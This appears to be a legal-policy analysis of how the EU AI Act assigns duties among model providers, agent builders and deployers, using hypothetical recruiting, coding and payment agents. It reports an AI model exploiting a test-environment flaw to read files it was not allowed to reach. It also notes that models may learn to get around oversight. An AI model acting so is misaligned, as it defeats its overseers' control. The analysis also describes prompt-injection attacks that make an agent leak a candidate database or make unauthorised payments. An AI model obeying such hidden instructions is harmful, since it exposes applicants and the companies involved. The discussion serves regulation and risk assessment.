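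No scaffold is the strongest for every model. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared three scaffolds on ten scenarios. Proprietary models tended to do best in their makers' scaffolds, while the open model GLM-4.6 gained 10.6% in a scaffold from Anthropic. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models trained on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A would have to try several scaffolds before calling any of them the best.

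Later scaffolds may be better still. Lewis's scaffold raised the results of the original model and three others without changing their weights, so a test that A had run with the older version would have understated what all four could do. Not every update helps, however. In another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's results and nearly doubled its token use.

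Falling prices are probably a bigger problem for the argument. A budget of 50 million tokens that only a well-funded group can afford today may later be affordable to many more people. If the success rate was still rising when A stopped its test, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI points out. McFadyen and colleagues also describe their results as a lower bound, although they allowed up to a thousand times the usual number of tokens.

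Systems that combine several models are another gap. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides a task among models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and combines their work. The larger version scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for the best of the three models alone. On a newer version of TerminalBench, it scored 82.1%, compared with 78.2%. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.2 points, and the system did worse than GPT-5.5 on one test of finding information in long texts.

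The developer reported these figures itself, and most of the single-model scores come from the models' providers, who may have used other scaffolds. Repeated runs on a similar benchmark can also differ by a few points. The results therefore do not show that combining models greatly increases ability, but they make it hard to claim that a test of A's model alone shows the most that any system including it can do.

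For misuse, the combination of models can matter more than a single model's test score. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) paired an advanced model with a weaker one on harmful tasks. The advanced model received only harmless related tasks, and the weaker one used the answers to complete the harmful task. Together they succeeded more often than either did alone. A could test its model's refusals thoroughly and miss this risk, because the model never receives a request that it should refuse.

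The upper-bound argument also applies only to capabilities. B's agent leaks C's database because B gave it too much access, not because its scaffold is especially good. A test using an agent that asks for approval before sending e-mail would underestimate the risk in B's product. For this kind of failure, A needs a test with loose permissions as well as one with a strong scaffold.

A strong test is therefore useful evidence about what weaker agents can do now, if A adds a margin for what it could not try. The results above suggest the margin should depend more on computing time than on the choice between good scaffolds. On coding tasks, changing the scaffold usually moved the score by a few points, while a larger budget let models complete cyber tasks seven times as long.

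### How much testing the law can demand

A could also object that it cannot test every integration. Ten scaffolds, twenty sets of tools and three computing budgets make 600 combinations, and popular coding scaffolds change more than twice a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. If Gringras is right that every configuration needs its own test, A could never finish testing.

The EU principle of proportionality requires a regulator's measures to be suitable for their aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and balanced, so that their disadvantages do not clearly outweigh their benefits. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to the tests that Article 55 requires. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

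A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues write that it must take the context into account, including a model's "access conditions or platform integration", because risk usually depends on both the model and its surroundings. A test that ignored how customers use the model could therefore fail at this first step, and its low cost alone would not make it proportionate.

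A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. The burden includes money, staff time and interference with the provider's business. If a mock mailbox with invented candidates reveals as much as access to B's real product, the AI Office should accept the mock mailbox. To weigh what a test would reveal against its burden, a regulator would also consider the model's apparent risk and the provider's size. Mougan and colleagues list system integrations and the number of potential users among the early signs of risk, so A could expect to do more testing if thousands of firms connected its model to their e-mail.

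They recommend starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. The first test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, so the provider might be able to stop there. If the model succeeds, the provider could move to BountyBench, which more closely resembles the work of security experts, or to CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

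This works only if the first test makes the task easier than it would be in reality. A model with no tools or a very low token limit has a harder task than a real attacker's agent, so its failure would not justify stopping. Mougan and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions can also serve as a first test, but Gringras found that the format alone changed some scores considerably, which is a reason for caution.

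More realistic tests can create risks of their own. During outside testing, for example, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. A regulator would have to weigh such risks, and the expense, against what the test might reveal. But proportionality does not always favour less testing. Mougan and colleagues point out that EU law also contains a precautionary principle, which is a strong reason to continue until the evaluators are reasonably confident in their estimate of the risk.

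For agents like B's, A could begin by placing instructions in a few hundred web pages and giving its model a mailbox that sends e-mail without approval. If the model never obeyed the instructions, even after repeated attempts in several scaffolds, A would have a good reason not to build a more elaborate test. If it sometimes obeyed, A could add a realistic database, more computing time and the safeguards it offers to customers, and measure how much each changed the result. Hardy and colleagues estimate that choosing tests according to what limits their reliability can cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 83%, so testing in more settings need not cost more.

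## What system providers and deployers must do

B remains responsible for the agent it sells, even if A tests its model in every setting A can foresee. B's duties under the Act depend mainly on whether that agent is a high-risk system.

The technology inside an agent has little influence on which duties apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sets out nine categories of agent, most of which use a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens CVs has to meet all the requirements of Chapter III, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, although both may use the same model.

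### When an agent is high-risk

B's agent is high-risk because B intends it for recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, make it hard for B to argue otherwise. The guidelines are not binding, and consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a post by a compliance vendor, the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

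B might first require a recruiter to approve every decision. Under the draft, this does not affect the classification, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is already required of high-risk systems, so B cannot also use it as a reason to escape the high-risk classification.

B cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3) if its agent estimates how well each candidate would do a job. That is profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like people's reliability or performance at work, and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. It otherwise covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

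Finally, B could split the agent into five small programs for searching, extracting, comparing, ranking and scheduling, and claim that most of them are procedural. The European Commission would treat them as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and it mentions agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A scheduling tool could still be exempt if it is separable from the rest. Another paragraph of the draft, read literally, would deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, but this may be loose drafting.

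One of the Commission's examples shows how easily an agent can move into the high-risk class. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. A recruiter who asks an agent for "five welders near Lyon" has specified almost no qualifications, so the model may add its own requirement, such as ten years' experience.

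### General-purpose agents and disclaimers

Suppose Company F sells an office agent that can read files, browse the web and send e-mail. Its advertising never mentions recruitment, but any employer could ask it to rank a folder of CVs.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, F's agent could be high-risk from the start. If F presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment use in the terms of service would not be enough if a video on F's website showed the agent sorting CVs. F would have to describe the limits clearly and consistently in all its materials.

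The law firm DLA Piper (2026) starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, determines its purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. This only partly fits the draft. If paragraph 12 already makes F's agent high-risk, an employer who uses it for recruitment does not change its risk class, and F is the provider. The user's choice of purpose matters most when F has properly excluded recruitment.

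F could also object that paragraph 12 stretches the Act. Article 3(12) bases the intended purpose on what the provider specifies, whereas foreseeability is part of the separate definition of misuse. The Commission distinguishes the two in the draft but then treats foreseeable uses as evidence of intended purpose. Article 25 also expressly allows for general-purpose systems that are not high-risk. But if F could avoid high-risk status by not mentioning high-risk uses, it could sell its agent to hundreds of personnel departments and leave all the duties to them.

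*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this as a dilemma for companies like F. They can exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare through contracts and technical restrictions, or they can design the agent for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. Exclusion is much cheaper, so many companies will probably choose it. Employers who ignore the exclusion would then have the duties, although they know least about how the agent works.

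### How a user becomes a provider

Article 25(1) makes another company the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. C would become the provider if it put its own name on B's agent, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It would also become the provider if it substantially modified B's agent, for example by adding a component that scores recorded interviews, and the agent was still high-risk. Finally, C would become the provider if it took a system that was not high-risk, such as F's office agent with a clear exclusion, and changed its intended purpose to recruitment.

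Changing the purpose of most products takes some engineering, but changing an agent's purpose may take only one sentence in the system prompt. A standing instruction to rank every applicant looks like a change of purpose, but it is less clear whether C becomes a provider when a single recruiter pastes in three CVs. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended, requires a provider to ensure that its system meets all the high-risk requirements. As a provider, C would have to document and assess software it did not write, with whatever cooperation F owes it under Article 25(2).

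### Risk management and logging

From December 2027, B will have to show that its recruiting agent meets the requirements before selling it. For a recruitment system, B carries out this conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. B must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the agent against thresholds B set in advance. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, so it should expect short-staffed recruiters to read only the top five names.

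B could test for bias by submitting a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name. If the agent shortlists 30% of one group and 24% of the other, B has found a problem without any help from A. But B may not be able to tell whether the bias comes from A's training data or B's own instructions, or whether it also affects groups and languages that B did not test. B also cannot know whether A's next model will behave the same way. B therefore needs A to describe the model's known limitations and give notice of any changes.

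Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs should help people recognise when the agent is becoming risky or has changed substantially. Since B's software passes every message between the model and the tools, B can record which pages the agent read, what it stored in memory, and who approved each e-mail. After the leak of C's candidate database, B could use these records to find the web page with the hidden instruction.

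B cannot record what happens only on A's servers. If A's API runs the web search, B may see the results but not the pages that A's software rejected. B may also not know exactly which version of the model answered, or whether one of A's filters blocked part of the reply. Even a complete log would contain only what the model wrote, and the reason it gave for a ranking may not be the real one.

### Human oversight

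Under Article 14, B must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Stopping the agent is fairly simple, because the model can do nothing further once B's software stops sending it text. B can do this without A, unless some of the tools run on A's servers.

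Overseeing the steps in between is harder. If a recruiter had to approve each of sixty actions, the agent would save little time, and the recruiter would probably soon approve everything without reading it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

B could respond by requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences. Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so not every step needs the same scrutiny. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the software choose the form of oversight for each action, based on factors such as who is affected and how confident the model is. B's agent might search job boards freely, but wait for a recruiter's approval before rejecting anyone. This would help with rejections, but less with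 candidates the agent never found, because no recruiter would know to ask about them.

A model may also have learned in training to get around oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies this as a risk of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. B can check whether its agent ever sends an e-mail without approval, but it did not see how A trained the model or what A rewarded. A is better placed to look for this tendency in many settings.

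### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. B must state its agent's accuracy in the instructions for use. The agent must also cope with errors and resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example through instructions hidden on a website.

B's best protection against such instructions is to limit what the agent can do through software outside the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends this approach and reports that the draft European standard on cybersecurity gives the example of an e-mail assistant that needs permission only to read messages, not to send or delete them. B's agent does have to send e-mail, but B's software could refuse to send attachments or to write to anyone except the candidates in the current search. The database would then stay where it was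 even if the model obeyed the hidden instruction.

Without A, B cannot rule out that somebody tampered with the model's training data. B can attack its own agent and count how often it fails, but this covers only the attacks B thought of.

For most of these duties, B also has no harmonised standard to follow, so it cannot yet benefit from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The others are still in development. In April, *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported more than 400 requests for changes to the risk management draft alone.

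### What C must do

C has fewer duties than B. Under Article 26, as summarised in INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, C must follow B's instructions, arrange human oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and tell B about risks. The people overseeing the agent need the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

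These duties apply to C's order that recruiters read only the top five names. If B's instructions require recruiters to review the whole shortlist, C is not following them. C has also taken away some of the authority its recruiters need for proper oversight. If the instructions do not mention the issue, C has a better defence, and B will have to explain why it failed to foresee an obvious shortcut.

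C must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. C controls its own candidate database, which may contain mostly men because of C's past hiring, but not the websites that the agent reads.

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work (European Commission, *Article 26*). This would cover employees of C who apply for an internal vacancy. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that outside candidates also have a right to know that C is using such a system in decisions about them.

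If C were a city council instead of a private manufacturer, it would normally also have to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is seeking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for this assessment. The template would give the council a list of questions, but the council would depend on B for many of the answers, and B in turn depends on A.

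### When behaviour changes after the assessment

B assesses its agent before selling it, but the agent may behave differently a year later because its memory has accumulated notes on past searches or because A has replaced the model. If recruiters keep choosing candidates from two schools, the agent may start to favour those schools even though B has not changed its code.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable "behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If B cannot trace how its agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot tell whether the change is ordinary adaptation or a substantial modification that needs a new conformity assessment.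 B would also struggle to show that the agent is still accurate enough and that its risks are still acceptable.

The best reply is that B can make most of this drift traceable. A language model's weights do not normally change while customers use it, so the changes come from the memory, instructions and tools, the information the agent finds, and new versions of the model. B can keep dated copies of much of this. It could also run the same 500 test applications every month. If the ranking had moved towards the two schools, B could delete the notes about them and rerun the test to see whether the preference disappeared. Article 43(4) also allows a provider to plan for a system that continues to learn. Changes that B described in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

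This reply is convincing for an agent with a limited memory and a fixed model version. It is weaker if A updates the model without telling B, or if a thousand customers each have an agent with its own memory, because B would then have a thousand slightly different agents to test. So B may have to give up some of the adaptability that customers want, or at least reset the memory regularly, but the argument does not rule out high-risk agents in general.

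### Whether accuracy suits an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues have a more basic criticism of Article 15. They find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are conceptually ill-suited to measuring an agent's performance. They argue that robustness comes closest but is hard to achieve in practice.

Their vending machine shows the difficulty. At one point, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When somebody told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. An accuracy score works well for a system that labels photographs, because each label is right or wrong. A score for running a shop would probably not have tested for behavior like this.

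Consistency has similar problems. B's agent might find five good welders in a different way each time, which would be harmless. It might also consistently leave out the same qualified group, which would be unlawful.

Article 15 requires an *appropriate* level of accuracy but does not prescribe a measure, so B could count how many searches end with a suitable shortlist and no unauthorised action. Consistency in Article 15 means maintaining the required performance over time, so the agent need not give identical answers. The risk management process under Article 9 should cover harms that do not affect the score, such as a leak during an otherwise successful search.

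This makes the requirements workable for the recruiting agent, since B can at least compare its rankings with those of experienced recruiters. But it gives B a lot of discretion, and B could choose a flattering measure or test the agent only in B's own office. Until there are agreed methods for testing agents, C may learn very little from a declared accuracy of 94%.

### A coding agent outside the high-risk class

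Suppose B uses A's model for a second product, a coding agent that writes software, runs it and fixes the errors. Annex III does not list software development, so this agent is generally not high-risk. It could be high-risk if B intended it as a safety component in managing an electricity grid, or advertised it as an agent for any task on a computer.

| | B's recruiting agent | B's coding agent |
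|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Yes | Generally no |
| Risk management, logging and human oversight | From December 2027 | Not required |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15 | From December 2027 | Not required |
| Deployer duties under Article 26 | From December 2027 | None |
| Bans and applicable transparency rules | Yes | Yes |
| Testing the agent for dangerous capabilities | Only for risks connected with its purpose or foreseeable misuse | Not required |

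The coding agent may well be the more dangerous of the two. It can run programs and may have access to a customer's servers, and its ability to find security flaws can be used to exploit them as well as to repair them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, but that standard supports Article 15, which does not apply to the coding agent.

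The bans do not fill this gap either, because none of the nine prohibited practices on the European Commission's list concerns cyberattacks. Even fewer duties apply to an agent released under a free and open-source licence, because Article 2(12) exempts it from the Act unless it is high-risk or falls under Article 5 or 50 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

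General law still applies. B must protect personal data, and a customer who uses the agent to break into a network commits a crime. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may apply if the agent's code goes into such products. But that law is about making products hard to attack, and it does not require B to find out before release whether its agent can attack others.

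If A is careful, its tests may cover much of this risk. Coding agents are among the most foreseeable uses of its model, so under the broad reading of Article 55, A should test the model in a similar scaffold. This is also the best argument against requiring B to run such tests. Most AI systems pose little risk, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of small firms to repeat expensive cyber tests on the same model.

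The argument fails if B's scaffold adds an ability that A did not foresee. It also fails if B switches to Company E's model, which is below the computing threshold, and the Commission has not designated that model. B's scaffold with E's model might be just as good at breaking into networks as an agent built on A's model, but neither B nor E would have to test for it.

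## What companies must tell each other

A company that builds an AI system on another company's model depends on the model's provider for information about the model. The provider, in turn, relies on that company to learn how its customers use the model. The Act requires the provider to share information with the system builder, but it does far less to make the system builder report back.

A's main duty to inform B is in Article 53 and already applies. Article 25 adds rules for high-risk systems, and these rules start in December 2027 for recruiting agents.

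### What A must give B

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date documentation for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. B is entitled to this documentation for both its coding agent and its recruiting agent, because the duty does not depend on whether the system is high-risk. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty if the models meet certain conditions and are not in the systemic-risk class.

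The Code of Practice provides a form for meeting the duty. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani mark each field as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers like B. B learns which types of input the model accepts, what A's usage policy permits, and which kinds of system can include the model and which should not. The recommended length is up to 300 words for that last field and 20 for the model's architecture. B gets only a range for the number of parameters, while the AI Office can obtain the figure itself. A gives the reasons for its main training decisions only to the authorities, and only on request.

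Suppose B wants to know how often the model follows instructions hidden in web pages. The form has no field for test results or known failures, so A can complete it without giving this information. B can then ask A for it. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory has 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, to supply further information that B needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system and to comply with the Act.

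Gardhouse and colleagues consider the duty underspecified. A provider could report that its model performs well on a wide range of tasks and add a few general caveats, and the Act gives B limited means to demand more. B can complain to the AI Office about a suspected infringement, but it may need an answer sooner than the office can provide one, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on.

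A can also invoke trade secrets, since Measure 1.2 does not override the protection of confidential business information. This is a good reason to withhold the model's weights or details of its training data, but a weaker reason to withhold a failure rate. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that suppliers may still regard performance figures as commercially sensitive, and suggests sharing them under a non-disclosure agreement. A trusted third party could check the most sensitive material and give B only the conclusion.

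### Whether B gets the results of A's safety tests

Article 55 requires A to evaluate its model for systemic risk, but not to send B the results. Under the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office receives all results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

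B's best way to get more detail is therefore to request it under the Transparency Chapter. The request would probably fail for A's tests on biological weapons, which have little to do with recruitment. It should succeed for a test in which A gave the model a mock mailbox and counted how often hidden text made it send data away, because B's agent also reads web pages and sends e-mail. A could disclose how often the attacks succeeded without disclosing the attacks. A would also have to describe the test setting, because it can greatly change the success rate.

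There seems to be no systematic study of what model providers send to integrators. Public documents give only an indirect and uneven picture. Some system cards report the success rates of attacks in several settings, which is more than the form requires, but most of the developers compared by the Future of Life Institute had published nothing about elicitation. Schnurr reports that companies building AI systems are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties, and that the delay in standards makes clarity harder to get. These requests suggest that the information the companies have does not answer their questions, though Schnurr gives no figures.

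### When a customer makes a system high-risk

Article 25(2) applies when one company takes over another's system. If Employer C turns F's office agent into a recruiting tool, C replaces F as the provider of that particular system. F must still "closely cooperate" with C and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply.

The 2024 version of the Act already contained this general duty. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, specifies that it includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For example, F might have to tell C that F's agent tends to overlook files at the end of a long folder, and provide a test account in which C can submit a thousand invented applications without sending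 real e-mails. The word "targeted" suggests that C cannot demand access to everything.

F owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer who ignores the exclusion has all the duties of a provider and no right to F's help. This is fair to F, which should not have to support a use it has ruled out, and it may deter some employers. But it does not protect the candidates, because the employer, now the provider, may be unable to assess the agent properly.

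If F's own advertising contradicts the exclusion, F may itself be the provider of a high-risk system, which carries much heavier duties than cooperation. The exception also fits badly when a company puts its own name on B's recruiting agent, because the agent is already high-risk and B can hardly specify that it must not become so.

Article 25(2) applies to the initial provider of an AI *system*. If F built its agent on A's model, F must tell C about known failures, but A has no duty to C under Article 25(2). F may not know which failures come from the model. A could have a duty under Article 25(2) if it sells a general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant with web search, and a customer turns that system into a recruiting tool.

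### The written agreement with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose product goes into it must have a written agreement. It must specify what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can "fully comply" with the Act.

The paragraph's 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, applied to suppliers of "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes". The 2026 wording inserts "AI model" after "AI system", so a model supplier can no longer argue that its model is not on the list.

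That argument was already weak. The paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exclusion that would be unnecessary if the rule had never covered models. Schnurr, writing shortly before the amendment was adopted, also read "components" as including models. However, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described the provisional deal as "extending" the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models, so at least some people thought the old text did not cover them.

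The open-source exemption protects, for example, a volunteer who publishes a small program for reading PDF files. Without it, the volunteer would need an agreement with every company that used the program in a high-risk system. Lawmakers presumably left general-purpose models out of the exemption because these models shape most of what an agent does, and B can't learn enough about a model from its licence.

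This matters most for a provider like Company E, which publishes its weights under an open licence and whose model is not classed as posing systemic risk. Article 53 may exempt E from giving B documentation, but Article 25(4) still requires E to have an agreement with B if B builds a high-risk agent on E's model. E may never have heard of B, which only downloaded the weights. E could attach standard terms to the download, but it is unclear whether terms written for everyone would cover what B needs for its particular system.

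The amendment also makes it less clear whether a free speech-recognition model is exempt. The list of supplies now mentions models separately from components, but the exemption still mentions only tools, services, processes and components. The better reading is that the model is still exempt, because the words "other than general-purpose AI models" imply that models count as components.

### What B could ask for

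The parties can decide how they cooperate, but in Schnurr's view they cannot agree to drop the duty altogether. Schnurr proposes terms for their cooperation agreements, several of which would help B with problems it cannot solve alone. A could describe how the model's performance varies between uses and what tends to make it worse. It could share relevant logs from its servers when B suspects a fault. It could also announce updates unprompted, since B cannot ask about a change it does not know of.

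According to Schnurr, B can request only the information it needs to meet a specific duty under the Act, and it can request more about a product or service that greatly affects the system's risks. On this view, B could ask A many questions about the model, but could ask the company that supplies the agent's calendar only a few.

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, so their protection is less clear here. This looks like a drafting error, since paragraph 3 is about product manufacturers and does not cover information sharing. A can still rely on Recital 88, which Schnurr cites for the protection of suppliers' trade secrets.

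Agents also make the written agreement difficult, because they choose some of their suppliers while they run. B's agent might query a salary database that B has never heard of. The database's owner doesn't know that a high-risk system is using it, and no one signs an agreement. The open-source exemption usually doesn't help, because a service that is free to use is rarely open source.

Schnurr would therefore apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider about that system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Information would pass from one contract partner to the next. For instance, if B rents A's model through a cloud company, the cloud company would have to obtain from A the information that B needs.

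This would keep the duty from spreading to every website an agent visits. But the wording of Article 25(4) contains neither limit, and the second would let A exclude high-risk uses and leave B to find another model. Schnurr acknowledges that the chain also has a gap, because Article 25(4) largely leaves open what A owes the cloud company. B would still have its claim under Article 53, which does not depend on a direct contract with A. The paper presents Schnurr's own views, but it belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

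Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts can make companies cooperate as much as agents require. Companies that make an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act affects them mainly through these contracts. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help small firms that cannot negotiate with a large supplier. The AI Act Service Desk's text on these terms still mentions only tools, services, components and processes, but the office could presumably include AI models as components.

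### What B and C must tell A

No provision discussed so far requires B to tell A that B has given the model a new tool. C must report risks in a high-risk system to B, the system's provider, but need not tell A. The agreement under Article 25(4) exists so that B can comply with the Act, and does not have to help A comply with Article 55.

The *Code of Practice* cannot fill this gap, because it binds A but not B. Signatories recognise that cooperating with downstream providers is important and "may involve entering into agreements to share information" about systemic risk. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easy for downstream providers and users to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities, but B does not have to use the reporting channel that A provides.

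The rest depends on A's contracts. A could require customers to notify it before they let an agent spend money, or forbid this use. It could then close the account of a customer who broke the rule. The Code lists collecting information about such breaches and the incidents they cause as one example of monitoring after release. But a ban can make customers more secretive, and a licence for downloadable weights is much harder to enforce than the terms of an API.

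B also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A sells its own recruiting agent, so a description of B's next feature would be useful to a competitor. If B reports that its agent has failed, A may restrict B's access. A could reduce these worries by promising to use this information only for safety work and to keep it from its product teams.

B may still have to reveal details about its agent to get help from A. A can't say how the model handles payments in B's agent unless B explains what the agent can pay for and who approves the payments. B's questions may be one of A's better sources of information about new uses of the model.

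### B gives its agent a way to pay

Suppose in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, B lets its recruiting agent buy job advertisements and reimburse candidates' travel costs. B rents the model through A's API and has a contract with a payment company.

| From | To | Information | Basis | Must they share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | How the model behaves with payment tools | Article 53(1)(b) and the agreement under Article 25(4) | Yes, if B needs it, but the extent is unclear |
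| Payment company | B | What B needs to comply with the Act | Agreement under Article 25(4) | Yes |
| B | C | The new function, its limits and how to oversee it | Instructions for use | Yes |
| B | A | That the agent can now pay | A's contract or usage policy | Only if A's terms require it |
| C | B | Risks that C notices | Article 26 | Yes |
| B | A | Payments that went wrong | A's contract or usage policy | Only if A's terms require it |
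| A | AI Office | A material change in how customers use the model | Code of Practice | Yes, if A has signed the Code and knows of the change |

Before the launch, B asks A how often the model can be tricked into paying the wrong person. If A has tested this, B can argue that it needs the result to manage the agent's risks. If A has not, Article 53 does not clearly require A to run a new test for B. B would have to run the test itself, perhaps with technical access agreed with A under Article 25(4).

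If the payment function is a substantial modification, B also needs a new conformity assessment. But B carries out the assessment itself, so A would not learn of the change that way either.

A might notice the new tool in its API traffic, but it can't tell from a log entry for a tool called "pay_invoice" how much the agent may spend. One customer's new tool is also unlikely to change A's systemic risk assessment enough to require an updated report to the AI Office.

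Suppose a fake job board hides an instruction on its website, and the agent pays €900 for advertisements that never appear. C notices the missing money and tells B. B changes its software so that the agent can pay only approved companies. The Act's rules on sharing information between companies may require nothing further. A does not learn that its model followed the hidden instruction, and other firms whose agents can make payments using the same model remain exposed.

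If A does find out, B's competitors still depend on A to warn them. A must keep its documentation up to date, but the form has no field for new failures. An agreement under Article 25(4) could close this gap, and Schnurr suggests that suppliers report serious incidents from other systems that use the same model. Such a clause would protect only customers with high-risk systems, unless A offered it to all its customers.

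Many agents that handle money are not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes customer service agents that process refunds and accounting agents that trigger payments, and finds that they become high-risk only in particular cases, such as when they help decide whether somebody gets credit. If B sold an ordinary refund agent, the table rows that depend on Article 25(4), Article 26 and the instructions for use would not apply. B could still ask A for documentation under Article 53, but the Act's high-risk rules would not require B to warn C about the agent's limits, or C to tell B when the agent paid the wrong person.

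## Who receives incident reports and who supervises

When B's agent pays €900 to a fake job board, B may never tell A. Such information can also be passed on through reports to public authorities. The Act sets separate reporting rules for providers of systemic-risk models and providers of high-risk systems.

Article 55(1)(c) requires A to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A, as the model's provider, may therefore have to report incidents in systems that belong to somebody else.

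The loss of €900 is too small to count. The leak of C's candidate database might count, because data protection is a fundamental right in the Union and sending hundreds of CVs to a stranger probably breaches data protection rules. A single leak is probably not a systemic risk, but neither Article 3(49) nor point (c) of Article 55 mentions systemic risk. Read literally, these provisions may require A to report an incident that Article 55 did not require it to prevent. A could reply that it must report only "relevant information", and that a leak at one employer is not relevant in an article about systemic risk.

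### Deadlines for model providers

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has to report an incident if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if the signatory has good reason to suspect that it did. In the leak, A's model followed the hidden instruction, so A would have to report it even though B had given the agent access to the database.

| Harm | Model provider under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system under Article 73 |
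|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the deadlines for a first report. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, so the Code goes further than the Act when a breach causes none of the listed harms.

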